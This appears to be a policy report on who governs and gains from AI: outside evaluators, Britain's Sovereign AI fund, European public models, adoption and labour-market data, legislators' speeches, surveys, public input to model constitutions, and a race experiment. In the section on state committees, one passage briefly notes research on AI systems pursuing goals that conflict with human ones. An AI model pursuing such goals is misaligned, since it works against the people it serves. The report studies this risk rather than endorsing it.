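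Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Their access is comparable, but a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change, whereas METR can only report what it finds. SB 53 requires developers to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but does not require them to involve any. A company that dislikes its evaluators' findings can decline to renew the arrangement, which gives evaluators a reason to be cautious. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes the leading companies as creating a national structure for governing themselves.

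### Britain's public AI fund

Governments can also set terms when they give companies money. Britain launched its £500 million Sovereign AI fund in April 2026 to help AI companies "start here, scale here, and win everywhere" (Sovereign AI, *From investment to sovereignty*, 2026). The fund buys shares alongside private investors, usually for up to £10 million, and gives some companies time on public supercomputers. In *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026), Narayan, the minister responsible, says an independent committee makes most of the investment decisions. The aims he lists are to grow important AI companies and keep them in Britain, attract private capital and strengthen the wider industry, but they do not include safety.

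Darling writes in *Who owns the future?* that more than a third of the companies the fund has supported are US-owned, and that the government attached no conditions to its investments. His organisation, The New Contract, obtained the figures through freedom of information requests. The fraction probably describes very few companies. By July the fund had bought shares in three and agreed to provide computing to six, according to EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI*, so if those nine were the whole group, "more than a third" could mean four companies.

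The National Security and Investment Act lets ministers block takeovers of AI companies, though only on security grounds, so Darling goes too far in concluding that the state is helpless if one of these companies moves abroad or sells itself to a large American firm. Foreign ownership also affects control more than the return on the investment. If the fund pays £10 million for a tenth of a company that an American firm later buys for £500 million, taxpayers receive £50 million, but the engineers may move to California, and the buyer decides what they work on. A company that received only computing time might leave without paying anything back.

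The government does attach conditions elsewhere. The *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme*, run by Britain's science and technology department (DSIT), normally pays up to half the cost of commercial projects. It may pay up to 70 per cent if a project needs the extra money and will produce something of wide benefit, with enforceable broad access. Under a separate plan for £96 million of contracts, companies would keep the intellectual property they create, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund*. That makes the contracts attractive to start-ups but leaves most of the later profit with their owners.

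The fund can still affect which technologies exist. In November it invested in Fractile, a company in Bristol and London that is developing AI chips (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*, 2026). It is too early to tell whether these investments will produce anything that private investors would not have paid for.

### Public models in Europe

Some Europeans want the public to control the AI systems it helps pay for. Cominassi and Bani argue in *Who Decides What Public Money Builds* that a publicly funded model can still be closed to inspection and shaped by whoever builds it. They want voters, rather than suppliers, to decide what public AI is for, and hope to make this an issue in the 2027 French and Italian elections.

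The Barcelona Supercomputing Center trains the models for Spain's ALIA project on a public supercomputer and publishes them for others to use, in Spanish and in languages such as Catalan, Basque and Galician. Commercial developers have less reason to serve languages with few speakers, so ALIA is a fairly clear case of public money producing something the market would have neglected. Publishing the models lets researchers look for faults, but Spain can't recall a dangerous model once it is published. That risk is small for models well behind the frontier and would grow if Spain caught up.

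The European Commission's plans are much larger. Its 2025 action plan aims to mobilise €200 billion of investment in AI and build a network of computing centres, and a June 2026 package proposes laws on chips, cloud computing and AI. Most of these measures are meant to reduce Europe's dependence on American and Chinese suppliers. Cominassi and Bani object that the measures would secure Europe's capacity without settling what it is for. A European company could use a publicly funded data centre to build the same products as its American rivals and keep the profits, unless the terms of access required something else.

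## Data on use, income and access: who gains so far

Public programmes such as Britain's fund and Spain's language models are meant to change who builds AI and who gains from it. Researchers have good counts of who builds models, rougher estimates of who uses them, and a few careful studies of jobs and pay, but nobody has a good measure of who receives the profits.

### Who builds the models

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counts the notable models on a list that Epoch AI keeps. Of the 95 models from 2025, American organisations helped to make 50, Chinese ones 30 and South Korean ones 5. Canada, France, Hong Kong and Britain had one each. Companies made 87 of the 95 without a university's help, and three companies, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, released 42.

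Epoch's researchers choose these models by hand for technical advances, historical importance or frequent citation, so the list is incomplete. It can include several versions released by one company in a year and may omit a useful model for a small language. A count is also a poor measure of quality. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index*.

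A few companies supply most of the world's AI hardware. Nvidia accounts for over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country.

Most AI funding in the United States is private. Stanford HAI reports that the US government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, while private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025 alone. The public figure leaves out tax relief and much general research funding, but including them would not close the gap.

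### Which countries use them

Microsoft publishes the most detailed international estimates of AI use. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8 per cent of the world's people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026. The company starts with anonymous records of activity on its own platforms, then adjusts for each country's devices, internet access and population.

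Microsoft reported that the share of the world's working-age population using AI rose to 18.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. The United Arab Emirates led with 73.3 per cent, followed by Singapore with 64.3 per cent, according to RYT9's *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง UAE-สิงคโปร์นำ* (2026). The United States ranked 21st with 33.0 per cent, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). That article also gives figures for the Global North and the Global South, roughly the richer and poorer countries.

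| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North's rate divided by South's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) described this as a widening divide. The gap has widened in percentage points, but the ratio has hardly changed, because use has grown by about a quarter in both groups since early 2025. The Global South has far more people, so by these figures it has about two-thirds of all users.

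The estimates are weakest for the poorest countries. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that Microsoft assigns a country its regional average when it lacks enough data, which is why several African countries have identical figures. Our World in Data adds that coverage is also thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China, and that the count omits AI built into other software. The count also ignores how much people use AI, so someone who asks a chatbot for one recipe counts the same as a programmer who uses it all day. Microsoft also sells AI, which gives it an interest in presenting low use as a problem to solve.

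### Which workers gain or lose

The most detailed recent evidence on jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses American records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. The paper ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could affect and divides them into five groups.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15 per cent. Experienced workers show no such gap, and there is no sign of job losses across the whole economy.

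Employment of young people fell mostly because employers hired fewer of them, not because they dismissed more. It fell in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to Anthropic's Claude. In occupations where people mostly use Claude to help them work, employment was flat or rising, especially for older staff. This fits the task model, in which automation and new tasks have opposite effects. However, Anthropic's own software sorted the conversations into these two types of use.

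Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. Young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations did 18 percentage points worse than those in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees reduces the difference to 9 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Graduates may be having a bad few years for other reasons. AI may also hurt graduates in particular because it is good at what universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

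The ADP sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that the gap is smaller in national surveys, and that the difference between the two sources comes mainly from education, health care and public administration.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found no effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours in Denmark two years after ChatGPT's release, and ruled out effects larger than 2 per cent. The study linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to monthly government records up to December 2024, according to Humlum and Vestergaard's research summary. Most employers in those occupations had introduced chatbots, and workers had taken on new tasks such as generating content. An earlier version, *Large Language Models,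 Small Labor Market Effects*, found no effect in early-career jobs either.

The two studies are too unlike each other to credit Danish unions or the Danish welfare state with the difference in results. The Danish records end 18 months before the American ones, and the American gap grew during that time. The Danish study also compares workers and workplaces that adopt chatbots with those that don't, so it would miss a fall in graduate hiring if employers everywhere cut back because they expect AI to improve.

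The American study found that employers have adjusted through hiring and left base pay largely unchanged. But base pay excludes bonuses and company shares, so the study would miss much of what AI engineers have gained, and they benefit most in Jackson and Kanik's model. Microsoft reports that the number of software developers in the United States rose by 8.5 per cent in 2025, to a record of about 2.2 million, but an occupation can grow while the people trying to enter it do badly.

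### Who receives the profits

Companies rarely report separately what they earn from AI. *Microsoft's AI buildout* (Hess, 2026) reports that Microsoft's revenue passed $331 billion in the year to June 2026, including over $100 billion from its cloud business, Azure. These figures don't show how much Microsoft gains from AI, because Azure also runs ordinary websites and databases, and revenue doesn't account for costs.

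Adding up the revenues of AI companies would count some money several times. Suppose a customer pays a developer $20, the developer pays $15 of it to a cloud company, and the cloud company pays $10 of that to a chipmaker. The three companies report a total of $45 in revenue, although the customer spent only $20.

Company accounts suggest that chip suppliers have so far done better than model developers. Nvidia made a profit of about $120 billion on revenue of about $216 billion in the year to January 2026. Microsoft reported that its stake in OpenAI reduced its profit by $3.1 billion in the three months to September 2025. Such accounts are more reliable than estimates of use because auditors check them, but these figures come from only two companies, and a developer investing heavily may lose money now and earn a great deal later.

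Profits go to shareholders as dividends or a higher share price. The Federal Reserve estimates that the richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares and mutual funds that households hold outside pension plans. Workers own a larger share when pensions are counted, and foreigners own many American shares. Nobody has traced AI profits to the people who receive them, so the general pattern of share ownership is the best available guide.

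### Countries with similar incomes

National institutions don't seem to explain most of the differences in use, because neighbours with similar incomes and institutions often have different rates in Microsoft's figures for early 2026. The rate was 48.6 per cent in Norway and 31.2 per cent in Denmark, although both have strong unions and large welfare states. It was 47.8 per cent in France and 31.1 per cent in Germany, although the same European laws on data and AI apply in both.

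Some of this is probably measurement error. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks people directly whether they use generative AI. In its 2025 survey, about 56 per cent of Norwegians and 48 per cent of Danes had used it, and Denmark's share was the highest in the EU. The gap between the two countries is 8 points in that survey, compared with 17 in Microsoft's data, so Denmark may not be behind in the way Microsoft's ranking suggests.

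AI use is more clearly linked to income. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* finds that the gap in use between countries widens sharply where output per person is below $20,000 a year. People also use AI less where the main language has little text to train models on, as in Malawi and Laos, even after adjustment for income and internet access. The World Bank classes both South Africa and Thailand as upper-middle-income, but South Africa's usage rate was 23.1 per cent in early 2026, as IT-Online reported, while Thailand's was 12.4 per cent. Language may be one reason for the difference, since English is common in South Africa.

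South Korea shows how quickly a language barrier to AI use can fall. Its rate of use rose from 30.7 per cent in late 2025 to 40.6 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Microsoft dates the start of the surge to the release of OpenAI's GPT-5, which was much better in Korean than earlier models. In Japan, where use is also growing quickly, Microsoft gives some credit to national policy. The evidence in both cases is mostly timing. But if Microsoft is right about Korea, engineers in California did more for Korean users in a few months than most ministries could have, and no Korean institution had any control over their decision.

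Public institutions still have a large indirect influence on who benefits from AI, because they help to determine who has electricity, internet access and schooling. Microsoft reports that about two-thirds of people in the Global South have internet access, and just under half of those online have basic digital skills. In the Global North, the figures are 90 and 70 per cent.

### Workers on the board

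Institutions inside companies may affect how employers use technology once they have it. The best causal evidence comes from Germany, where the law gave workers a third of the seats on the supervisory boards of many companies. In August 1994 parliament abolished this requirement for new stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept it for existing ones. *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, compares companies founded shortly before the change with those founded shortly after.

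Jäger and colleagues found that companies with workers on the board had more capital, both in total and per worker, contrary to the common fear that owners will invest less if workers can claim part of the return. These companies also outsourced less and employed somewhat more skilled staff. But they did not pay higher wages for the same workers, and a larger share of income went to capital.

The result weakens the case that giving workers seats on the board will spread the gains from AI. With a third of the votes, workers can hear about an investment early and argue over its form, but shareholders can still outvote them on pay. The result also weakens the theory that firms respond to powerful workers by choosing technology that replaces them, since these firms shifted towards skilled staff. However, the companies were fairly small, and they invested in buildings and machines, well before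 chatbots.

In *Robots, Digitalization, and Worker Voice* (2021), Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdin and Fabio Landini found that, in a survey of more than 20,000 European workplaces, those with employee representatives were more likely to use robots and data-analysis software. Belloc and colleagues do not claim that representatives caused this, and well-run employers may have both.

German works councils, which represent staff within a workplace, have more direct power over software. An employer needs their consent to introduce technology that can monitor employees, and since 2021 the councils have been able to call in an expert at the employer's expense when AI is introduced. Virginia Doellgast, Ines Wagner and Sean O'Brady (2023) described, though only in case studies, how representatives in German and Norwegian service companies used such rights, together with data protection law, to limit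 automated monitoring and discipline.

The rights also have gaps. In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting employees use ChatGPT, partly because they used their own accounts and the employer could not see what they typed. No study of AI is yet as good as the one on German boards. An equally good study would have to compare similar workplaces, some of which got a works council for reasons unrelated to technology, and follow hiring and pay after both groups adopted the same system.

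### An AI adviser in Kenya

Some people gain more than others even when everyone has the same access. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2023), Nicholas Otis and colleagues tested this with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. They gave a random group a GPT-4 adviser that answered questions over WhatsApp, and gave the others a standard business guide.

On average, the AI adviser made no difference to revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing well before the trial gained about 15 per cent, while those who had been struggling did about 8 per cent worse. Both groups used the adviser. An early version of the study attributed the losses to the harder problems that struggling owners asked about. Later work placed more emphasis on the generic advice they followed, such as cutting prices.

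Advice to cut prices can hurt a small business. Suppose a stallholder sells 100 snacks a day at 50 shillings each, and each costs 40 to make, so her daily profit is 1,000 shillings. If she cuts the price to 45, she has to sell 200 a day to make the same profit. An experienced trader may see the problem at once and ask for another idea.

The trial used a 2023 model, and later studies have found more equal results in some settings. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied about 5,000 customer-service agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant. With it, the agents resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average, and novices gained most. The assistant had learned from good agents in the same job, so its suggestions were usually relevant, and users did not have to work out what to ask.

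In Nigeria, Martín De Simone and colleagues (2025) tested six weeks of after-school English lessons in which students used a chatbot with guidance from teachers. Students at every level learned more than those who were not offered the lessons. The largest gains went to girls and to students who were already doing well. A 2025 study in 15 Kenyan clinics found that clinicians made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors with an AI system that automatically checked their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. OpenAI took part in that study, so an independent replication would be useful.

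In all three cases, an employer, a school or a clinic had chosen a task and fitted the system to it, while the struggling shopkeepers had only a chatbot and their own judgement. None of these experiments varied the institution while keeping the model the same, so it is only a guess that this support explains the difference in results. If it does, paying for teachers and clinics that help the worst-off use AI will do more for them than giving everyone a subscription.

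### Depending on someone else's model

Most countries have no frontier developer, so their people use AI on terms set by foreign companies and governments. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) argues that American and Chinese companies largely control Africa's access to AI. It cites Huawei's plan to invest $430 million in African data centres, Alibaba's cloud services in South Africa and Microsoft's partnership with the Emirati company G42. Only 26.8 per cent of the states with measurements showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability, and no African country had an AI safety institute.

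Dependence on a foreign AI supplier can harm a country in at least three ways. The supplier can raise its prices or cut off access, as foreign users of Anthropic's Fable discovered in June 2026; Riso takes that episode as a warning to Europe. The profits go abroad, where the customer's government can't easily tax them. And the supplier decides what to test and improve, so a model may be unsafe in Hausa for years without the supplier noticing. In *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, Vashistha (2026) complains more generally that the rest of the world has little say in how companies build, test and govern AI.

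The main reply is that many good models are now free to download. In 2025, models with unrestricted open weights were the second most common kind of notable release, after models that customers access through the developer's servers. A ministry that has downloaded the weights can keep using them whatever the US or Chinese government does. It can also train the model further in local languages and inspect how it behaves. Free models help even a ministry that prefers a foreign company's service, because it can threaten to switch if the price rises.

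The reply is strongest for ordinary office work, where a model some months behind the frontier is good enough, and weaker for defending computer networks, where attackers may have a better model. Running a model also takes chips and electricity. If the hardware costs $10,000 a month to rent and a foreign service charges one cent per request, a tax office that makes two million requests a month would halve its bill by running its own model. A rural clinic that makes 5,000 requests would pay $10,000 instead of $50, unless the government ran one system for all its clinics.

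Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek at two to four times the rate elsewhere, helped by its free chatbot. This weakens dependence on American companies, but people who use the chatbot rely on DeepSeek's servers and are subject to its refusals, just as ChatGPT users rely on OpenAI. Only those who run the model's weights themselves avoid that dependence, and they still rely on a foreign developer to publish the next version.

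### Why early shares may not last

Most of these figures describe the first four years after ChatGPT's release, so they may not show who will gain later. Robert Allen estimates that British wages started to catch up with productivity only after 1840. A comparison made that year would have correctly shown wages lagging, but it would have been a poor guide to the next few decades.

Profits can shift just as much. Nvidia earns so much partly because its customers want more chips than anyone can make, and high profits attract competitors. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that since 1948 American innovators had kept only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations, with most of the rest going to consumers through lower prices. If AI follows that pattern, the people who use it well will receive more of the gains than the people who own it.

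AI may not follow this pattern. The consumers Nordhaus studied mostly had jobs, and cheap goods are little help to someone whose labour nobody wants to buy. Competition may also fail if only two or three companies can afford to train the best models. Under Korinek and Stiglitz's theory, how the gains are divided would then depend mainly on taxes and on who owns the capital. We can learn almost nothing about either from today's employment figures, because wages are still most people's main income and no government has yet had to replace them.

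## What people choose in surveys, parliaments and experiments

Voters and legislators will decide whether anything replaces wages lost to AI. They have started debating AI and work while most people still have jobs, so researchers can record what they ask for before anyone has to pay for it.

### What legislators propose

For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A search for words about AI and automation in each country's languages found 19,411 possibly relevant speeches, and a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, picked out 5,317 that connected AI with work. Without access to the speaker's party, the model recorded whether each speaker described AI as a threat or an opportunity for workers, and what response the speaker proposed. A human coder read 538 of the speeches and agreed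 with the model about the relevance of 97.8 per cent of them.

Of the proposed responses, 55.2 per cent were to enable AI through investment, infrastructure or help for firms. Regulation and restriction made up 21.8 per cent, and training 20.6 per cent. Compensation, which includes unemployment insurance, shorter working hours and a basic income, made up only 2.3 per cent.

Few legislators, then, link AI to the kind of transfers that Korinek and Stiglitz think a country may eventually need. The figure may be a little too low, because the coding rules counted taxes meant to discourage automation as regulation. The study also leaves out speeches about unemployment insurance that don't mention AI. By contrast, the figure for regulation may overstate how much legislators want to restrain AI. The largest part of it, 36.1 per cent, concerned copyright, creative work and the media, and another 23.7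 per cent concerned regulation compatible with innovation.

Parties differed most over what AI means for workers. Radical-left speakers called it a threat in about nine in ten speeches where they took a view, and mostly wanted to regulate it. Conservative, liberal, Christian democratic and radical-right speakers described AI as an opportunity in roughly 80 to 86 per cent of such speeches and mostly wanted to enable it. The radical right's position is surprising, because earlier studies found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for radical-right parties. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally but leaned towards enabling AI, while greens saw more threat and were evenly split between enabling and regulating it.

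Governing parties were somewhat more likely than opposition parties to call AI an opportunity and to favour investment, even after adjustment for party family, country and year. Opposition parties leaned towards calling AI a threat and favouring regulation. This gap was smaller than the one between party families, and it doesn't show that taking office changes a party's views.

All these positions could still change. Speeches about AI and work made up well under 1 per cent of all speeches even in 2026, although the share of AI speeches that mentioned work rose from 18.0 per cent in 2023 to 33.8 per cent in 2026.

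### State committees and African governments

American state committees also gave more space to benefits than to risks, in reports that were supposed to consider both. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) scored the 18 reports that these committees had published. For each of nine areas, they gave a report 0 if it left out AI's benefits, 1 if it mentioned them briefly and 2 if it discussed them properly, and they scored risks the same way. On government services, the reports together scored 30 out of a possible 36 for benefits and 21 for risks. On health they scored 23 and 17, and on agriculture no committee mentioned any risk.

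The committees raised discrimination and misinformation nearly as often as researchers do. But none discussed AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, compared with 48 per cent of the research documents. The comparison is a little unfair, since those documents came from a collection of works that catalogue AI risks, whereas many of the committees had to advise on how state agencies could use AI.

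Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, found a similar imbalance in Africa. They read the AI strategies of 13 countries and the African Union, and 35 speeches and official statements. They rated emphasis on development high in all 14 strategies and attention to safety low in six. Governments that discussed risks focused mostly on disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs. They said little about technological dependence or the concentration of power, though Kenya's strategy discusses the power of platforms.

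These ratings rest on two readers' judgement, and strategies often promise more than a ministry can deliver. Ethiopia's strategy, for example, scored medium to high on safety, but speeches by the country's leaders scored low. Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed said in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI".

A government that is short of hospitals and electricity may reasonably put development first. Iluobe and Selvan reply that safety should not wait, because disinformation and misuse of surveillance are already doing harm in Africa. Poverty can't fully explain the preference for adoption, because legislators in rich countries share it.

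### What voters say they want

Voters sound more cautious. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare, and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to protect people's safety or strengthen innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. In this design, called a conjoint experiment, the researchers combined the features at random so they could estimate how much each one affected the choice.

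People chose safety proposals about 56 per cent of the time and innovation proposals about 44 per cent, a gap of 12 percentage points. The preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as large. Both proposals had the same aim in roughly 43 per cent of pairs, which narrows the gap. By a rough calculation, people who had to choose between the two aims picked safety about 60 per cent of the time.

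Safety came out ahead in all seven countries, though in China the difference could be due to chance. International rules were less popular in China and the United States, where they would matter most for an AI race. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference.

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that current regulation, especially in the United States, is out of step with what citizens want. Their results support the direction of this gap, but the proposals listed no drawbacks, so participants did not have to consider whether a safer rule would mean a worse product, a lost job or a lead for another country.

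The survey also didn't offer compensation as an alternative. In *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (2022), Aina Gallego and colleagues did ask about it in Spain. Workers who worried about technology were no more likely than others to demand compensation, but they did want policies to slow technological change. In *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), Baobao Zhang reported three experiments in which she told American workers about the effects of automation. The workers became more convinced that it threatened jobs, but their views on welfare, immigration and trade stayed the same.

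Both studies predate ChatGPT. If their results still hold, legislators who rarely propose compensation may represent their voters fairly well, and the least represented voters are those who want to slow the technology down. Chueri and Törnberg raise this possibility but caution that surveys and speeches from different countries and years can't establish it.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, found that those who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Perhaps people who think a technology is dangerous want their own army to have it.

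### Letting the public write a model's rules

Two AI companies have asked members of the public how their models should behave, which is one way to decide whose goals a system serves. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. The participants proposed 1,127 rules and cast 38,252 votes, according to *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024). The researchers selected rules with broad support, merged duplicates and rewrote the result as a list of principles, or "constitution". During training, a model used these principles to criticise and revise its own answers and to judge which of two answers was better.

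About half of the ideas in the public's constitution were also in the one Anthropic wrote. The public put more weight on impartiality and on making the chatbot accessible to people with disabilities. The researchers trained one model on each constitution and found the two equally capable, helpful and harmless, but the public's model showed less social bias. Anthropic later took a principle about disability rights from this exercise and added it to Claude 3's constitution, so the public had a small but traceable influence on a commercial product.

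*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that such a process is a form of majority rule. The researchers had partly guarded against this by sorting voters into groups with similar opinions and favouring rules that had support in every group. But this also removed the most contested questions, such as whether AI should put the needs of marginalised communities first, so the method can't settle people's disagreements. *C3AI* (2025) adds that nobody had yet checked how closely a model trained in this way follows each principle.

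In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each read between 5 and 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. The people and the model agreed about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

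The 80 per cent is hard to interpret because OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on human preferences. Its rankings may have matched people's for that reason, whatever the Spec contained.

To turn disagreements into new rules, OpenAI had a reasoning model propose changes to the Spec and test whether they brought its rankings closer to people's. A researcher also read the responses and drafted changes by hand, which was slower but caught things the automated method missed, such as the need to recognise indirect signs that a user was suicidal. OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. It did not ask the participants whether the final wording matched what they had meant. It also published no comparison of models trained with and without the changes, so only the document is known to have changed.

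OpenAI continued this work in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which had people write down the criteria behind their rankings. Scores based on these criteria predicted rankings that had not been used to produce them. The criteria make it easier to see why people prefer an answer. Still, both companies chose the questions and kept the final decision, and neither asked the public whether to build the next model or how fast.

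### People playing the race

The models of competition assume that developers calculate their best move. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) instead analysed the choices of 338 online participants, who raced in pairs for money as companies developing a technology.

In every round, each player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned more immediately. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won 100 points, which were shared if players tied. But any winner, sole or tied, could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development,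 to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

A race of nine rounds shows how strong the temptation was. The table gives approximate average earnings in points.

| Maximum risk | Each player, if both are always safe | One player who is unsafe once against a safe rival | Each player, if both are always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 7 |

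A player who makes a single unsafe move breaks the tie and wins the whole prize, so the move is well worth making even at the highest risk. The rival, who played safe throughout, gets about 9 points.

Participants often chose unsafe development in all three groups. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful with a maximum risk of 90 per cent than with 60, but found no difference. This also contradicts the game theory, in which starting safe and then copying the rival is the only equilibrium at 90 per cent but not at 60. People's general willingness to take risks, which the researchers had measured beforehand, did not predict how they played either.

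The rival's behaviour did predict unsafe choices. When the players were level and a participant had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the rival had just been unsafe. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which companies hold back only as long as their rivals do. It also suggests that one careless developer could lead others to be careless, although the researchers warn that their analysis doesn't isolate cause and effect.

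The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Among players who had just played safe against a safe rival, those further ahead were less likely to turn unsafe, but this result was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, so the patterns need to be tested again with new players. Stafford and colleagues' prediction that a desperate laggard will gamble remains plausible, but this experiment does not settle it.

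The research organisation RAND runs exercises with people closer to real decisions. By Girven's count, it had held 52 sessions of nine scenarios with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions in which players advised an American president. The players first learned that China would spend $200 billion to build artificial general intelligence within 12 months. Then an American company claimed to have built it already and asked for government support.

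Players who expected a lasting advantage from arriving first wanted an aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing normal procedures. Those who worried more about the technology's dangers were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. In the formal models, the modeller sets the values of the prize and the danger, but the players disagreed about both after hearing the same briefing. They also wanted a government able to check quickly whether a company's claim was true. The exercises are meant to prepare officials for a crisis, so they are a poor guide to how often real officials would choose each course.

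### Wanting a rule while racing

Surveys can predict real decisions that resemble the survey question. Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Teppei Yamamoto (2015) compared conjoint surveys with referendums in which Swiss residents had voted on individual immigrants' applications for citizenship. The surveys came close to reproducing how much each characteristic of an applicant had mattered in the real votes. Lundgren and Tallberg's results may therefore be a fair guide to how people would vote on AI rules. They are a much worse guide to what a chief executive or defence minister will do when a rival pulls ahead, because the respondents faced no rival and risked nothing by their answers.

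Public support also does little by itself. A 2023 poll cited in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) found that about 60 per cent of respondents backed a six-month pause in AI development, but the leading companies continued their work.

Players in the race experiment would have the same selfish reason to support a binding rule as the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, but only if the risk was high enough. With a maximum risk of 90 per cent, a rule requiring both players to play safe would raise their earnings from about 7 points each to 59. With a maximum risk of 10 per cent, the rule would slightly reduce both players' earnings, so they might oppose it even if an accident would hurt bystanders, whom the game leaves out.

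A more informative experiment would let players vote on a binding rule that holds them both to the same speed, once before the race and again when one of them is ahead. The leader would have a good reason to vote for the rule because it would preserve the lead. The player behind might support it at the start and reject it later, which would be a reason to agree on limits early.
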